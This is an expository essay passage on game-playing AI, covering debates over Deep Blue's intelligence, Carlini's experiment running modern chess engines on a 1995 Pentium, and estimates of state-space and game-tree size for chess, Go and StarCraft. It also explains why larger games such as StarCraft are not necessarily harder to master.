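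Herbert Simon disagreed in the same article. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. He admitted he had also been wrong about the method, since he had expected programs to win by selecting what to examine rather than by brute force. But Deep Blue did discard useless possibilities, and it had a sophisticated way of judging positions. Simon thought people combine the same ingredients in different proportions, and he was willing to call what the machine did thinking.

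Most people who denied that Deep Blue's win showed intelligence objected to its brute-force method, in which the machine runs blindly through billions of positions, while a grandmaster understands a position and considers a few dozen others. *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, an article from 1997, quotes Campbell himself as saying there was "no psychology at work" in the machine, and rates the machine less intelligent than the stupidest person.

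Kasparov briefly sensed intelligence in Deep Blue during the first game of their 1996 match. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described how the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He could see no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back, but he felt instinctively that it probably would. A program that searches far enough to find that it regains the pawn will make the same move without any instinct, so a human-looking move is weak evidence of a human-like process.

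Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, replied to the brute-force objection in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. McDermott argued that the critics assumed intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. Any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it explains nothing. The brain presumably works this way too, since no single neuron shows any intelligence.

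McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the current position with 10,000 positions studied earlier. When the right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, people call it insight. If a computer did the same, people could watch it check the positions one by one, and they would call the process blind. Grandmasters sincerely report that they look at very few positions, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

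McDermott doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does. He was arguing only that mechanical steps don't disqualify a machine from being intelligent. He called Deep Blue just a "little bit" intelligent because its abilities were so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it couldn't talk about the game it had just won.

McDermott also used the comparison with flight, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Hofstadter's. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men hardly disagreed about what the machine could do, but McDermott compared thinking to flying, while Hofstadter compared it to flapping, which is one way of getting into the air.

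Whether Deep Blue was "thinking" depends partly on how we choose to use the word, but it could do nothing besides play chess. If intelligence means the ability to deal with a wide variety of situations, Deep Blue showed that champion chess doesn't require it. If intelligence means whatever produces good decisions in some area, Deep Blue's win did show intelligence, but only at chess. People who feared or hoped for more in 1997 were often moving from the second meaning to the first.

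### Speed and better programming

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, believed that chess could have taught researchers a great deal about intelligence if they had cared less about winning. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in Science a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) returned to Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

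McCarthy described methods of reasoning that chess programmers had neglected during the race. Human players examine only the promising moves, and early programs did too. Programmers gave this up around 1969 because their programs sometimes discarded good moves, and computers had become fast enough to check every move. An early Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but programmers later abandoned this method too. Chess programs of the 1990s spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. They also could not divide a board into regions and analyze each somewhat separately, as people do with the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected that people would play it almost as well as the normal game, but that programs would no longer be able to search deeply.

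He later added a note saying he had learned that Deep Blue did skip some moves deep in its search. But he was confident that a program could play at champion level with far less computation, and he wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, perhaps by allowing one second per move on a personal computer of a single design.

Nearly thirty years later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran almost exactly this test. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) describes buying a used desktop computer with 64 MB of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor Intel released in November 1995. Such a machine would have cost four or five thousand dollars new, while IBM spent several million on Deep Blue. Carlini had language models write the code, and he tested Crafty, a competitive chess program of 1996, and Stockfish, the strongest today. The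 table gives their Elo ratings by thinking time per move.

| Program | Computer | 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern (Ryzen 7) | 2614 ± 97 | | |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | |
| Stockfish, simple conversion | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | |
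| Stockfish, tuned for the Pentium | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

With one second per move, the tuned version of Stockfish already played slightly above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800. McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needs far less computation than Deep Blue used.

Carlini estimates that the program would reach a rating of 3300 ± 87 at the pace of a tournament game. He extrapolated from faster games because one old computer can't play enough long ones. Tripling the time per move from 10 to 30 seconds added about 70 points. A tournament game allows some six minutes per move if the machine also thinks during its opponent's turn. That is 12 times as long as 30 seconds, or a little over two more triplings, which at 70 points each would bring the rating to about 3350. Carlini subtracted 50 points because longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

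His own measurements suggest that this caution was necessary. Between 1 and 10 seconds the program gained about 125 points per tripling of time, so the gains had already fallen sharply by 30 seconds. But even if the additional time brought no improvement, the program would be rated 3180, and by the Elo formula it would score about 90 percent against a player rated 2800. At 3300 it would score about 95 percent. The comparison is rough, since chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs and Kasparov earned his against people, but a gap of 400 or 500 points leaves considerable room for error.

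An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, an older version, was still rated about 3000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 personal computer. The program would have matched Kasparov on a processor available in 1994.

To find out where the progress came from, Carlini gradually added modern methods to the old Crafty. One orders moves by how promising they look and searches the less promising ones less deeply. Another records how wrong the evaluation function was in similar earlier positions and corrects for it. Both are distantly related to the methods whose loss McCarthy regretted. Carlini also improved how the program follows captures until a position is quiet, and replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network.

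These changes added about 720 points on the Pentium Pro at one second per move. Moving the unchanged 1996 version to a modern computer added about 615. Carlini therefore attributes 54 percent of the total gain of 1335 points to better programming. Press reports such as PurePC's *IBM wydał miliony na Deep Blue* (2026) and Notarianni's *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* (2026) emphasised this result. The 54 percent is a narrow majority, since the modernised Crafty on the old computer came out 104 points ahead of the old Crafty on the modern one, and the combined margin of error is about as large.

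A direct match gives stronger evidence. Carlini had a modern program on the Pentium Pro play 100 games against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. The modern program won 78, drew 17 and lost 5, which corresponds to an Elo advantage of more than 300 points.

Still, the programming gains depend partly on hardware. Modern computers helped to produce the evaluation function that the old Pentium runs. Training a neural network to evaluate chess positions takes far more computation than running it, and a programmer in 1996 who knew the method would have struggled to train the network on the computers of the time.

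Carlini's experiment refutes the claim that only a supercomputer could have beaten Kasparov, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue won through clever programming. By his figures, the best programs on ordinary computers in 1996 were rated about 2300, and Deep Blue about 2700. IBM's engineers lacked most of the later methods and compensated with 480 chips. Deep Blue didn't win through hardware alone, though, because those chips computed an evaluation function that included a lot of grandmasters' knowledge. Speed and knowledge can largely replace each other in chess, and Deep Blue used a great deal of both.

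This somewhat weakens the brute-force objection. Someone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent because it needed 36 billion positions per move would have to rate Stockfish on a Pentium more highly, since it needs only a tiny fraction as many. But Stockfish can't discuss a game or recognise a chess piece either, so McDermott's objection that the machine is too narrow applies equally to it.

### The AI effect

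The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed the idea around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler writes in *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, which gives them a motive to change the definition whenever a machine catches up.

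Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that people have little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour they can explain and predict, as *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts. He also knew of the opposite error, imagining intelligence in a computer that merely gives the impression of it, which is now called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. He wrote that playing chess against a machine gave a definite feeling of competing with something alive.

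After Deep Blue won, people thought less of chess as a test of intelligence. They may have changed the test because they didn't want a machine to pass it. Or they may have learned from Deep Blue that playing strong chess doesn't require general intelligence. It had been easy to believe otherwise when the only strong players were people, who also had general intelligence. Critics would change their minds after the win in either case, so the change alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

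Criticism from before the win is better evidence. Seventeen years before the match, Searle argued in his Chinese Room paper that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft paper that chess programming had become like "a sport and of a business". He also noted that Deep Thought, which had recently beaten its first grandmaster, had used millions of times as much computation as its opponent. Whether or not they were right, neither man formed his views to explain away Kasparov's defeat.

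Hofstadter openly changed his position, and his earlier prediction gave him a good reason. He had expected a champion chess program to be able to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could not, so he learned that chess was easier to separate from the rest of the mind than he had supposed. If it had been able to talk about poetry and he had still denied that it could think, the charge of moving the goalposts would be hard to answer. The visitors to IBM's website who decided after the match that chess was a poor test are harder to defend, because nobody recorded what they had thought of it before.

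Critics can also commit to a new test and accept the result. In 1996 Hofstadter named music and literature, arguing that they require a soul and chess does not. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level. In the same newspaper article, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without provoking an audit. A critic who names such a test and then finds a new reason to dismiss each machine that passes it is moving the goalposts.

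The win could also have been more informative than its critics allowed if Deep Blue's techniques had worked on many unrelated problems. That would have been evidence that chess had tested something general, even if the machine could only play chess. In their part of *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata expected powerful applications to come from Deep Blue.

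## How the size of a game is counted

Researchers who moved from chess to StarCraft often justified the choice by the size of the game. They measure size by the number of situations that can arise and by the number of ways a game can unfold. Both figures come from short calculations, but for StarCraft the results depend heavily on what they count.

### Situations and ways to play

The state space of a game is the set of all situations that can arise in it. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) calculates its size for tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Crosses move first, so a legal position has either equal numbers of crosses and noughts or one extra cross, which leaves 6,046. Some of these could arise only if a player had carried on after the opponent completed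 a line. Excluding these leaves 5,478.

The second measure, game-tree size, is roughly b^d, where b is the branching factor (the average number of choices open to a player at each decision) and d is the number of decisions. If every turn offered three moves and a game lasted four turns, it could unfold in 3⁴ = 81 ways. In tic-tac-toe the choices shrink from nine to one as the board fills, so Allis multiplies 9 × 8 × … × 1 and gets 362,880. Yong and Yong (2019), in *An estimation method for game complexity*, give the true number of games as 255,168, which is lower because many games end before the board is full.

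The tree is usually larger than the state space because players can reach the same position by different routes, and the tree counts every route separately. For example, Go on a 2 × 2 board has only 57 legal positions, but *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports 386,356,909,593 possible games.

Yong and Yong also tried a more careful way to estimate the size of a tree. Their computer plays many games with random moves. It multiplies together the numbers of legal moves at every turn of a game, then averages these products over all the games. A game that offers many choices is unlikely to come up by chance, and its large product makes up for this. In tic-tac-toe, ten runs of 2,000 random games each gave estimates between 248,988 and 260,562, close to the true number.

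The simple formula, b^d, is less accurate. For Connect Four, Allis assumed 4 choices over 36 turns, which gives about 5 × 10²¹, whereas random sampling gives about 8 × 10²⁸. For Othello, Allis's figure is 10⁵⁸ and sampling gives about 6 × 10⁵⁴. Allis was estimating a slightly different quantity, the number of final positions in a search just deep enough to determine the result of perfect play, and he used the average length of games between people. Still, the formula can easily be wrong by several powers of ten.

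### Chess

A chess game is usually assumed to last 80 turns, counting White's and Black's separately, with 35 possible moves at each turn. The game tree then has 35⁸⁰ lines of play. Since 35 is about 10^1.544, this is about 10^(1.544 × 80) ≈ 10^123.5, which Allis gives as 10¹²³. Writers often compare Shannon's similar figure, 10¹²⁰, with the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰.

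These inputs describe an ordinary game. White has only 20 possible first moves, and *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) notes that the figure of 35 applies to the middle of the game. Eighty turns is a typical length, but the rules allow far more. Labelle calculates in *The longest possible chess game* that a game can last 8,848½ moves before the automatic draw rules end it. He puts the number of legal chess games between 10^29,241 and 10^34,082.

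Shannon also estimated the number of chess positions. There are 64!/32! ways to put 32 different pieces on 64 squares, where 64! means 64 × 63 × … × 1. But each side's eight pawns are interchangeable, and so are its two rooks, two knights and two bishops. Dividing by (8!)² × (2!)⁶ to remove these duplicates reduces the count from about 5 × 10⁵³ to about 5 × 10⁴². As *Sequencing Chess* (2016) points out, the estimate does not account for captures or for promotion, in which a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece. It also includes many positions that no game could produce.

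Later writers disagree mostly because promotion is hard to account for. Allis included it and calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10⁵². He guessed that the true number was close to 10⁵⁰, the figure that Ontañón and colleagues use. Plaat gives 10⁴⁷, as does *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Ontañón, 2017). *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) gives 10⁴⁷ as an upper bound and 2 × 10⁴⁰ as the best one, but 2 × 10⁴⁰ applies only to chess without promotion. The mathematician Daniel Gourion has proved a bound of 4 × 10³⁷ for that case.

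The best estimate of the number of legal chess positions comes from John Tromp, the Dutch computer scientist who also counted the small Go games. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴* describes how he drew two million candidate positions at random. For each one, he and his helpers either constructed a game that leads to it or proved that no such game exists. In one sample of a million, 56,011 were legal, which gives a total of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴, according to Tromp's posts in *On the number of chess positions*. The familiar figure of 10⁴⁷ is therefore about 200 times too high, and 10⁵⁰ is about 200,000 times too high.

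### Go

A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty or hold a black or white stone, so there are 3³⁶¹ ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements, according to MathWorld. Only about 1.2 percent of them are legal, because a connected group of stones must have an empty point beside it to stay on the board.

Tromp and Farnebäck calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. No computer could list them all, so their program fills the board one point at a time and keeps track only of the edge of the filled part. Two partly filled boards with the same edge have the same legal completions, so the program can treat them as one case.

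For the game tree, Allis assumes 250 choices per turn and 150 turns. Since 250 is about 10^2.398, this gives 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10^359.7, or about 10³⁶⁰. Ontañón and colleagues use ranges of 30 to 300 choices and 150 to 200 turns, which give between about 10²²² and 10⁴⁹⁵.

### StarCraft

Ontañón and colleagues worked out the familiar StarCraft figures in 2013, for *Brood War*. They take a map of 128 × 128 squares, which has 16,384 places for a unit. A game may have between 50 and 400 units on the map at any moment, and they use 400. If each unit can be anywhere, regardless of the others, there are 16,384⁴⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10^1685.8, which they round down to 10¹⁶⁸⁵. This counts only the units' positions. Each unit also has hit points (the damage it can still take), energy and a current action, so they expect the full number to be larger.

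The branching factor is huge because a program can give orders to all its units at once. In Ontañón's example, ten units with five possible actions each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues studied battles of 15 units against 16 in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016). Each of the 15 units could move in eight directions or attack any of the 16 enemies, so there were 24¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ combinations at the start of the fight.

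Ontañón and colleagues make similar simplifications for the full game. They assume that units move in one of eight directions, that at most 16 enemies are in range, and that workers build only where they stand. Under these assumptions, a supply depot has one possible action, a soldier called a Ghost has 43, and most units have 20 to 30. Many units cannot act in a given frame because they are still recovering from their last action, so the estimate drops to about 10 actions per unit. A player with 50 units therefore has 10⁵⁰ combinations of orders, and a player with 200 units has 10²⁰⁰. A typical game lasts 25 minutes at 24 frames a second, so d = 25 × 60 × 24 = 36,000.

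Ontañón and colleagues do not calculate b^d, which is (10⁵⁰)^36,000 = 10^1,800,000, a 1 followed by 1.8 million zeros. With 200 units throughout the game, it would be 10^7,200,000. These figures count only one player's orders, whereas the chess tree includes both sides' moves. Including the opponent's orders would double the exponents.

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives a separate estimate, assuming 25 actions for each of 50 units and a game of 15 minutes, or 21,600 frames. The result, (25⁵⁰)^21,600, is about 10^1,510,000. This is fairly close to the earlier figure because having 25 actions instead of 10 raises the exponent by 40 percent, while the shorter game lowers it by 40 percent.

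The paper's estimate of the state space is much larger than 10¹⁶⁸⁵ because it includes more than each unit's location. The paper gives each unit 15 properties with 100 possible values each, and 50 more that are either on or off. That makes 100¹⁵ × 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵ possible conditions per unit, and (10⁴⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ situations for 50 units on each side. The paper prints the total as 100^(10⁴⁵), which swaps the base and the exponent and gives a number with about 2 × 10⁴⁵ digits instead of 4,501.

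Another slip appears in *Combat Models for RTS Games* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2016), which gives the branching factor as 30⁵⁰ to 30²⁰⁰. This is probably a misprint for 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰, since the paper later mentions a branching factor as high as 10²⁰⁰. Using 30 instead of 10 as the base would raise the low estimate of the game tree's size from 10^1,800,000 to about 10^2,659,000.

### Changing the assumptions

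A few recalculations show how sensitive the StarCraft figures are. They use the inputs above, but they are not published estimates.

Players place buildings on the map's 128 × 128 grid, but units walk on a grid four times as fine in each direction. On that 512 × 512 grid, 400 units have 262,144⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁶⁷ arrangements, and counting single pixels gives about 10²⁸⁹⁰. The number of units matters even more. The 128 × 128 grid gives 10¹⁶⁸⁵ arrangements with 400 units but only 10²¹¹ with 50, which is much closer to Go's 10¹⁷⁰.

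The original calculation also treats every unit as unique, so it counts a new situation when two identical soldiers swap places. Shannon removed such duplicates from his count of chess positions. Treating all 400 StarCraft units as interchangeable means dividing by 400!, about 10⁸⁶⁹, which leaves 10⁸¹⁷. That removes too many situations, since swapping a unit with an enemy's does create a new one. If each player has 200 interchangeable units, the result is about 10⁹³⁶.

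Even so, 10¹⁶⁸⁵ is probably a safe minimum for a map with 400 units, because the calculation omits more states than it double-counts. A Marine, the basic Terran soldier, has 40 hit points and waits 15 frames between shots. Those two values alone give it about 600 possible conditions in any one place. For 400 units, that multiplies the total by 600⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹¹¹, which is more than enough to offset dividing by 400! to remove the duplicates.

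The size of the tree depends mainly on what counts as a decision. A player who gives 300 commands a minute makes 7,500 decisions in 25 minutes instead of 36,000. If each were a choice among 10⁵⁰ combinations, the tree would shrink to 10^375,000. But a player who commands one unit at a time, with 50 units and 10 actions each, has only 500 possible commands, and 500^7,500 is about 10^20,242. This count ignores the exact timing of each command and the option of commanding several units together, but it describes what a person does with a mouse better than 10⁵⁰ combinations per frame.

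That figure is smaller than Labelle's minimum of 10^29,241 for chess, but the comparison is unfair, because Labelle counts every legal game of chess, however long, while 10^20,242 covers StarCraft games of ordinary length. Mixing methods can easily reverse the order of the games. Go would exceed every StarCraft estimate here if one counted all its legal games. *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) puts their number at more than a googolplex, or 10^(10¹⁰⁰).

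Programmers can also choose what counts as a decision. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) gives two figures for *StarCraft II*: about 10⁸ possible actions at a time if a program clicks on the screen as a person does, and more than 10¹⁰ if it gives orders directly to units. (The paper also lists 10¹⁶⁸⁵ as the state space of *StarCraft II*, although that estimate is for *Brood War*.) Other programs choose among ready-made scripts, such as attacking early with workers, building up the economy or defending against an attack. A bot that picked one of these three every three minutes would make eight choices in a 24-minute game, so there would be only 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of choices. The scripts would still have to control every unit, but the search would not have to consider each order separately.

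### What the numbers rule out

The table uses Tromp's estimate for chess and the published assumptions for the other games. d is the number of turns taken by both players in the board games and the number of frames in StarCraft.

| Game | State space | b | d | Game-tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 9 down to 1 | 9 | 362,880 |
| Checkers | 10¹⁸ | 2.8 | 70 | 10³¹ |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 35 | 80 | 10¹²³ |
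| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 250 | 150 | 10³⁶⁰ |
| StarCraft (Ontañón and colleagues) | 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | 36,000 | 10^1,800,000 to 10^7,200,000 |
| StarCraft (Synnaeve and colleagues) | 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁰ | 21,600 | 10^1,510,000 |

A computer can examine every position of a small enough game. In 1994, Allis put the limit at about 10¹¹ positions. Checkers exceeds this limit, but in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Plaat writes that the proof took months of computer time and that the researchers had to examine only the relevant lines of play.

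Chess has about 5 × 10²⁶ times as many positions as checkers. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and at that speed a machine would need about 8 × 10²⁸ years to examine every chess position once. Searching the game tree would take even longer, because alpha-beta pruning at its best would still leave about 10⁶² positions, roughly the square root of the tree's size.

In StarCraft, the same machine would need more than 10³⁴ years just to list one player's 10⁵⁰ combinations of orders for a single frame, and each frame lasts 42 milliseconds. Deep Blue could consider every legal move and look several moves ahead, but a StarCraft program cannot begin such a search unless it samples the possible orders or groups them, for example by treating nearby units of the same type as one.

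Chess, Go and StarCraft are therefore all too large to search exhaustively, by any of the published estimates. These estimates don't show whether a larger game is also harder to play well.

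## Why a larger game is not always a harder one

StarCraft has vastly more possible situations than chess, so people often infer that mastering it is a greater achievement. In *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, Robertson and Watson (2014) describe real-time strategy (RTS) games as hugely more complex than even Go. Partly for that reason, they call these games probably the best current setting for working towards human-level AI. Plaat repeats the estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible situations and adds that decisions in StarCraft are closer to real-world decisions than those in other games are.

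A game with more possible situations is not always harder to play well. Not everyone who builds StarCraft bots relies on the game's size to justify the work. Buro and Churchill (2012) wrote in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* that complexity by itself is "not a convincing motivation" for studying RTS games. They were interested in these games because people could outplay machines at them despite the complexity.

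### Nim, poker and Stratego

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 300 heaps of 0 to 999,999 counters each, the game has (10⁶)³⁰⁰ = 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible situations, more than the usual estimate for StarCraft.

Anyone who can write numbers in binary can play this game perfectly. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe the rule, which dates from 1901. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and adds up the columns without carrying, so a column comes to 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and to 1 if it contains an odd number. If every column comes to 0, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column come to 0. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two counters from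 the heap of 3:

| | Before the move | In binary | After the move | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heap | 3 | 011 | 1 | 001 |
| Second heap | 4 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Third heap | 5 | 101 | 5 | 101 |
| Sum without carrying | | 010 | | 000 |

The opponent then has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can make every column even again. This continues until the player takes the last counter. In the game with 300 heaps, the size of each heap has at most 20 binary digits, so a computer has to add up no more than 6,000 digits before each move.

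But Nim is surprisingly hard to learn by self-play. Zhou and Riis trained a program in the style of AlphaZero without giving it the winning rule, and it played well only with fewer than ten heaps. Their boards start with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, so a board with ten heaps has 2 × 4 × 6 × … × 20, or about 3.7 billion, positions. Chess has about 10³⁵ times as many, yet AlphaZero learned to play it better than any person.

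Zhou and Riis attribute the difference to how much a player can infer about a whole position from part of it. If half a chessboard is covered and White is a queen ahead on the other half, White is probably winning. In Nim, the visible heaps may give no clue about who is winning when even one heap is covered. Neural networks learn largely from such partial clues. Zhou and Riis used their own version of the method, so they haven't ruled out that another self-play program could master Nim, but adjusting the training settings hardly helped.

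A computer could also list all 3.7 billion situations and work out the winner of each. Ten-heap Nim is therefore easy for search, easy for a person who knows the rule and hard for this kind of learning. Whether one game is "harder" than another depends on the method or the player.

Poker also fits badly with a ranking by size. Ontañón and colleagues put heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of the game, at about 10⁸⁰ situations, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. The poker figure depends on how much money the players start with and which bets one counts. Although Go is the larger game by this estimate, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, ten months before the program Libratus beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit poker in January 2017. That gap is short and may only reflect how many researchers were working on each game.

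Programs took years longer to beat the best players at the board game Stratego than at Go. Each player has 40 pieces of 12 kinds, and the opponent sees only their backs. Each of the board's 92 usable squares is either empty or holds one of 24 kinds of piece, 12 for each player. That makes at most 25⁹² ≈ 10¹²⁹ arrangements, far fewer than in Go. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), a program called Ataraxos has beaten the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. It played 163 million games against itself and uses a second neural network to estimate which pieces the opponent is hiding. Fewer researchers probably worked on Stratego than on Go, but Stratego programs also had to deal with hidden pieces, which Go doesn't have.

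### Difficulties that the size leaves out

Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed RTS games as a research problem in a two-page paper, *Real-Time Strategy Games* (2003). The next year he and Timothy Furtak published a fuller version, *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*. They argued that computers had succeeded at slow board games with nothing hidden because most moves in them affect the whole game, so a machine can beat human planning by enumerating moves. They expected enumeration to fail in RTS games, and listed the problems a program would have to solve instead, including planning against an opponent in real time, acting under uncertainty, learning an opponent's habits, reasoning about space and time, managing resources and cooperating with allies.

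Buro and Furtak illustrate planning with a map from the RTS game *Warcraft II*. Strips of trees seal off each player's starting corner, and a gold mine lies in the centre. People soon realise they must cut through the trees at once to claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only after it had run out of gold, and lost. The winning plan is simple, but chopping wood brings no visible benefit for several minutes, so a program that searches step by step would have to look very far ahead to find it.

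In their survey ten years later, Ontañón and colleagues kept most of Buro's problems and added others, such as how to use human knowledge. Chess programmers had turned that knowledge into evaluation functions and opening books. StarCraft players had written many strategy guides and recorded thousands of games, but it was unclear how a bot could use them. Several of these difficulties would remain in a much smaller version of StarCraft.

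Hidden information is one source of difficulty. Suppose a Terran player's scout glimpses a few buildings in a Protoss base before it dies. The opponent may be preparing an ordinary army, or Dark Templar, soldiers that stay invisible unless a detector is nearby. The Terran player can build missile turrets to detect them, but that takes minerals that could have been used for tanks. A chess program can see the whole position it is scoring, while the Terran player has to weigh every possibility that fits what the scout saw. Sending another scout might help, but the player would have to give up a worker just to gain information, a trade-off that chess players never face.

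The players also choose at the same time. Ontañón (2012) points out in *Experiments with Game Tree Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* that minimax assumes they take turns. To see why this matters, suppose the Terran player has the following invented chances of winning.

| | Opponent prepares Dark Templar | Opponent prepares an ordinary army |
|---|---|---|
| Terran builds turrets | 80% | 40% |
| Terran builds tanks | 20% | 60% |

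Minimax assumes that the opponent sees the player's choice before replying. It therefore recommends turrets, which guarantee at least a 40 percent chance of winning, over tanks, which guarantee only 20 percent. But the opponent has to commit without seeing the choice. If the Terran player tosses a coin to decide, the chance of winning is 50 percent whatever the opponent does, since 80 and 20 average 50, as do 40 and 60. The best plan here is to choose at random, which a search for the single best move will never find.

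StarCraft also allows less time for each decision. At Deep Blue's speed, a program could examine about 8 million positions during one frame of StarCraft, compared with 36 billion during a typical chess move. When two armies meet, a Marine under fire can die if the order to retreat comes even a second late.

Many actions also take time to complete. A Terran siege tank can hit distant targets only after spending a few seconds anchoring itself, and it cannot move while anchored. A player who anchors the tanks too early lets the enemy walk around them, and one who waits too long loses them. Units therefore become free to act at different moments, so a program has no common turn after which to compare positions.

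David Churchill, Abdallah Saffidine and Buro adapted alpha-beta search to actions of different lengths in 2012, as Robertson and Watson describe. StarCraft's code is not public, and the game runs too slowly for a search to use it directly, so the researchers wrote a simplified simulator of its battles. In the simulator, their program won an average of 92 percent of evenly matched fights against standard scripts. It was also expected to win every fight against the AI built into StarCraft, but it won only 84 percent in the real game. The simulator left out collisions between units and the time they need to accelerate, and the program did worst where it had to hit and run. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it can calculate the exact position after any move.

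Finally, the result of a game comes long after the decisions that caused it. A player who builds one worker too few in the first minute may lose the game 24 minutes and more than 7,000 commands later. A program that learns only from wins and losses has to find out which of those commands caused the loss. At first it may not win at all. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, a web page by the developer of an agent for a small RTS game, reports that a program that starts with random moves on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general, so it has few wins to learn from. The developer's first agent therefore began by imitating human players.

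### Grouping units and dividing the game

Within a single game, more units usually do make the problem harder. Robertson and Watson describe an experiment in which a program learned by trial and error when each of its units should attack or flee. It learned to beat StarCraft's built-in AI on average in fights with three units, but none of its versions did so with six. Churchill and his colleagues could search battles with at most eight units on each side in the 5 milliseconds they allowed per frame.

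Much of this growth comes from treating every combination of orders as a separate choice. Twelve Marines with ten possible actions each have 10¹² combinations of actions. A program could instead divide them into three groups of four and give each group one of ten orders, such as "hold the ramp" or "retreat", which leaves 10³ = 1,000 combinations. If it then chooses each Marine's action separately to fit the group's order, it compares another 12 × 10 = 120 options. That makes about 1,100 options in total, instead of a trillion.

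The disadvantage is that the program can no longer find every good plan. Suppose the best move is for one Marine to run forward and draw fire while the other three shoot. If the program chooses each Marine's action separately, all four may run forward, or none may. Whether this matters depends on the fight, but a player who is much better at everything else can still win without such tricks.

Most StarCraft bots around 2013 had one part that chose a strategy, such as an early rush, another that moved groups of units, and another that controlled individual soldiers. Buro and Churchill report that many of these parts followed scripts based on expert play. The parts can also conflict, for example when one assigns a worker to scout and another assigns the same worker to gather minerals.

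In *Adversarial Hierarchical-Task Network Planning for Complex Real-Time Games*, Ontañón and Buro (2015) combined this division with game-tree search. Their planner breaks a broad task, such as attacking a base, into smaller tasks and finally into orders for units. It searches over ways to break down the task, so it needn't consider combinations of orders that serve no purpose. They tested the method in μRTS, a simplified RTS game for research.

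Bots no longer need such a division. *Pluto*, a bot for *Brood War*, uses a single neural network to run the economy and control the soldiers for all three races. It learned by self-play, follows no scripts and runs on an ordinary home graphics card.

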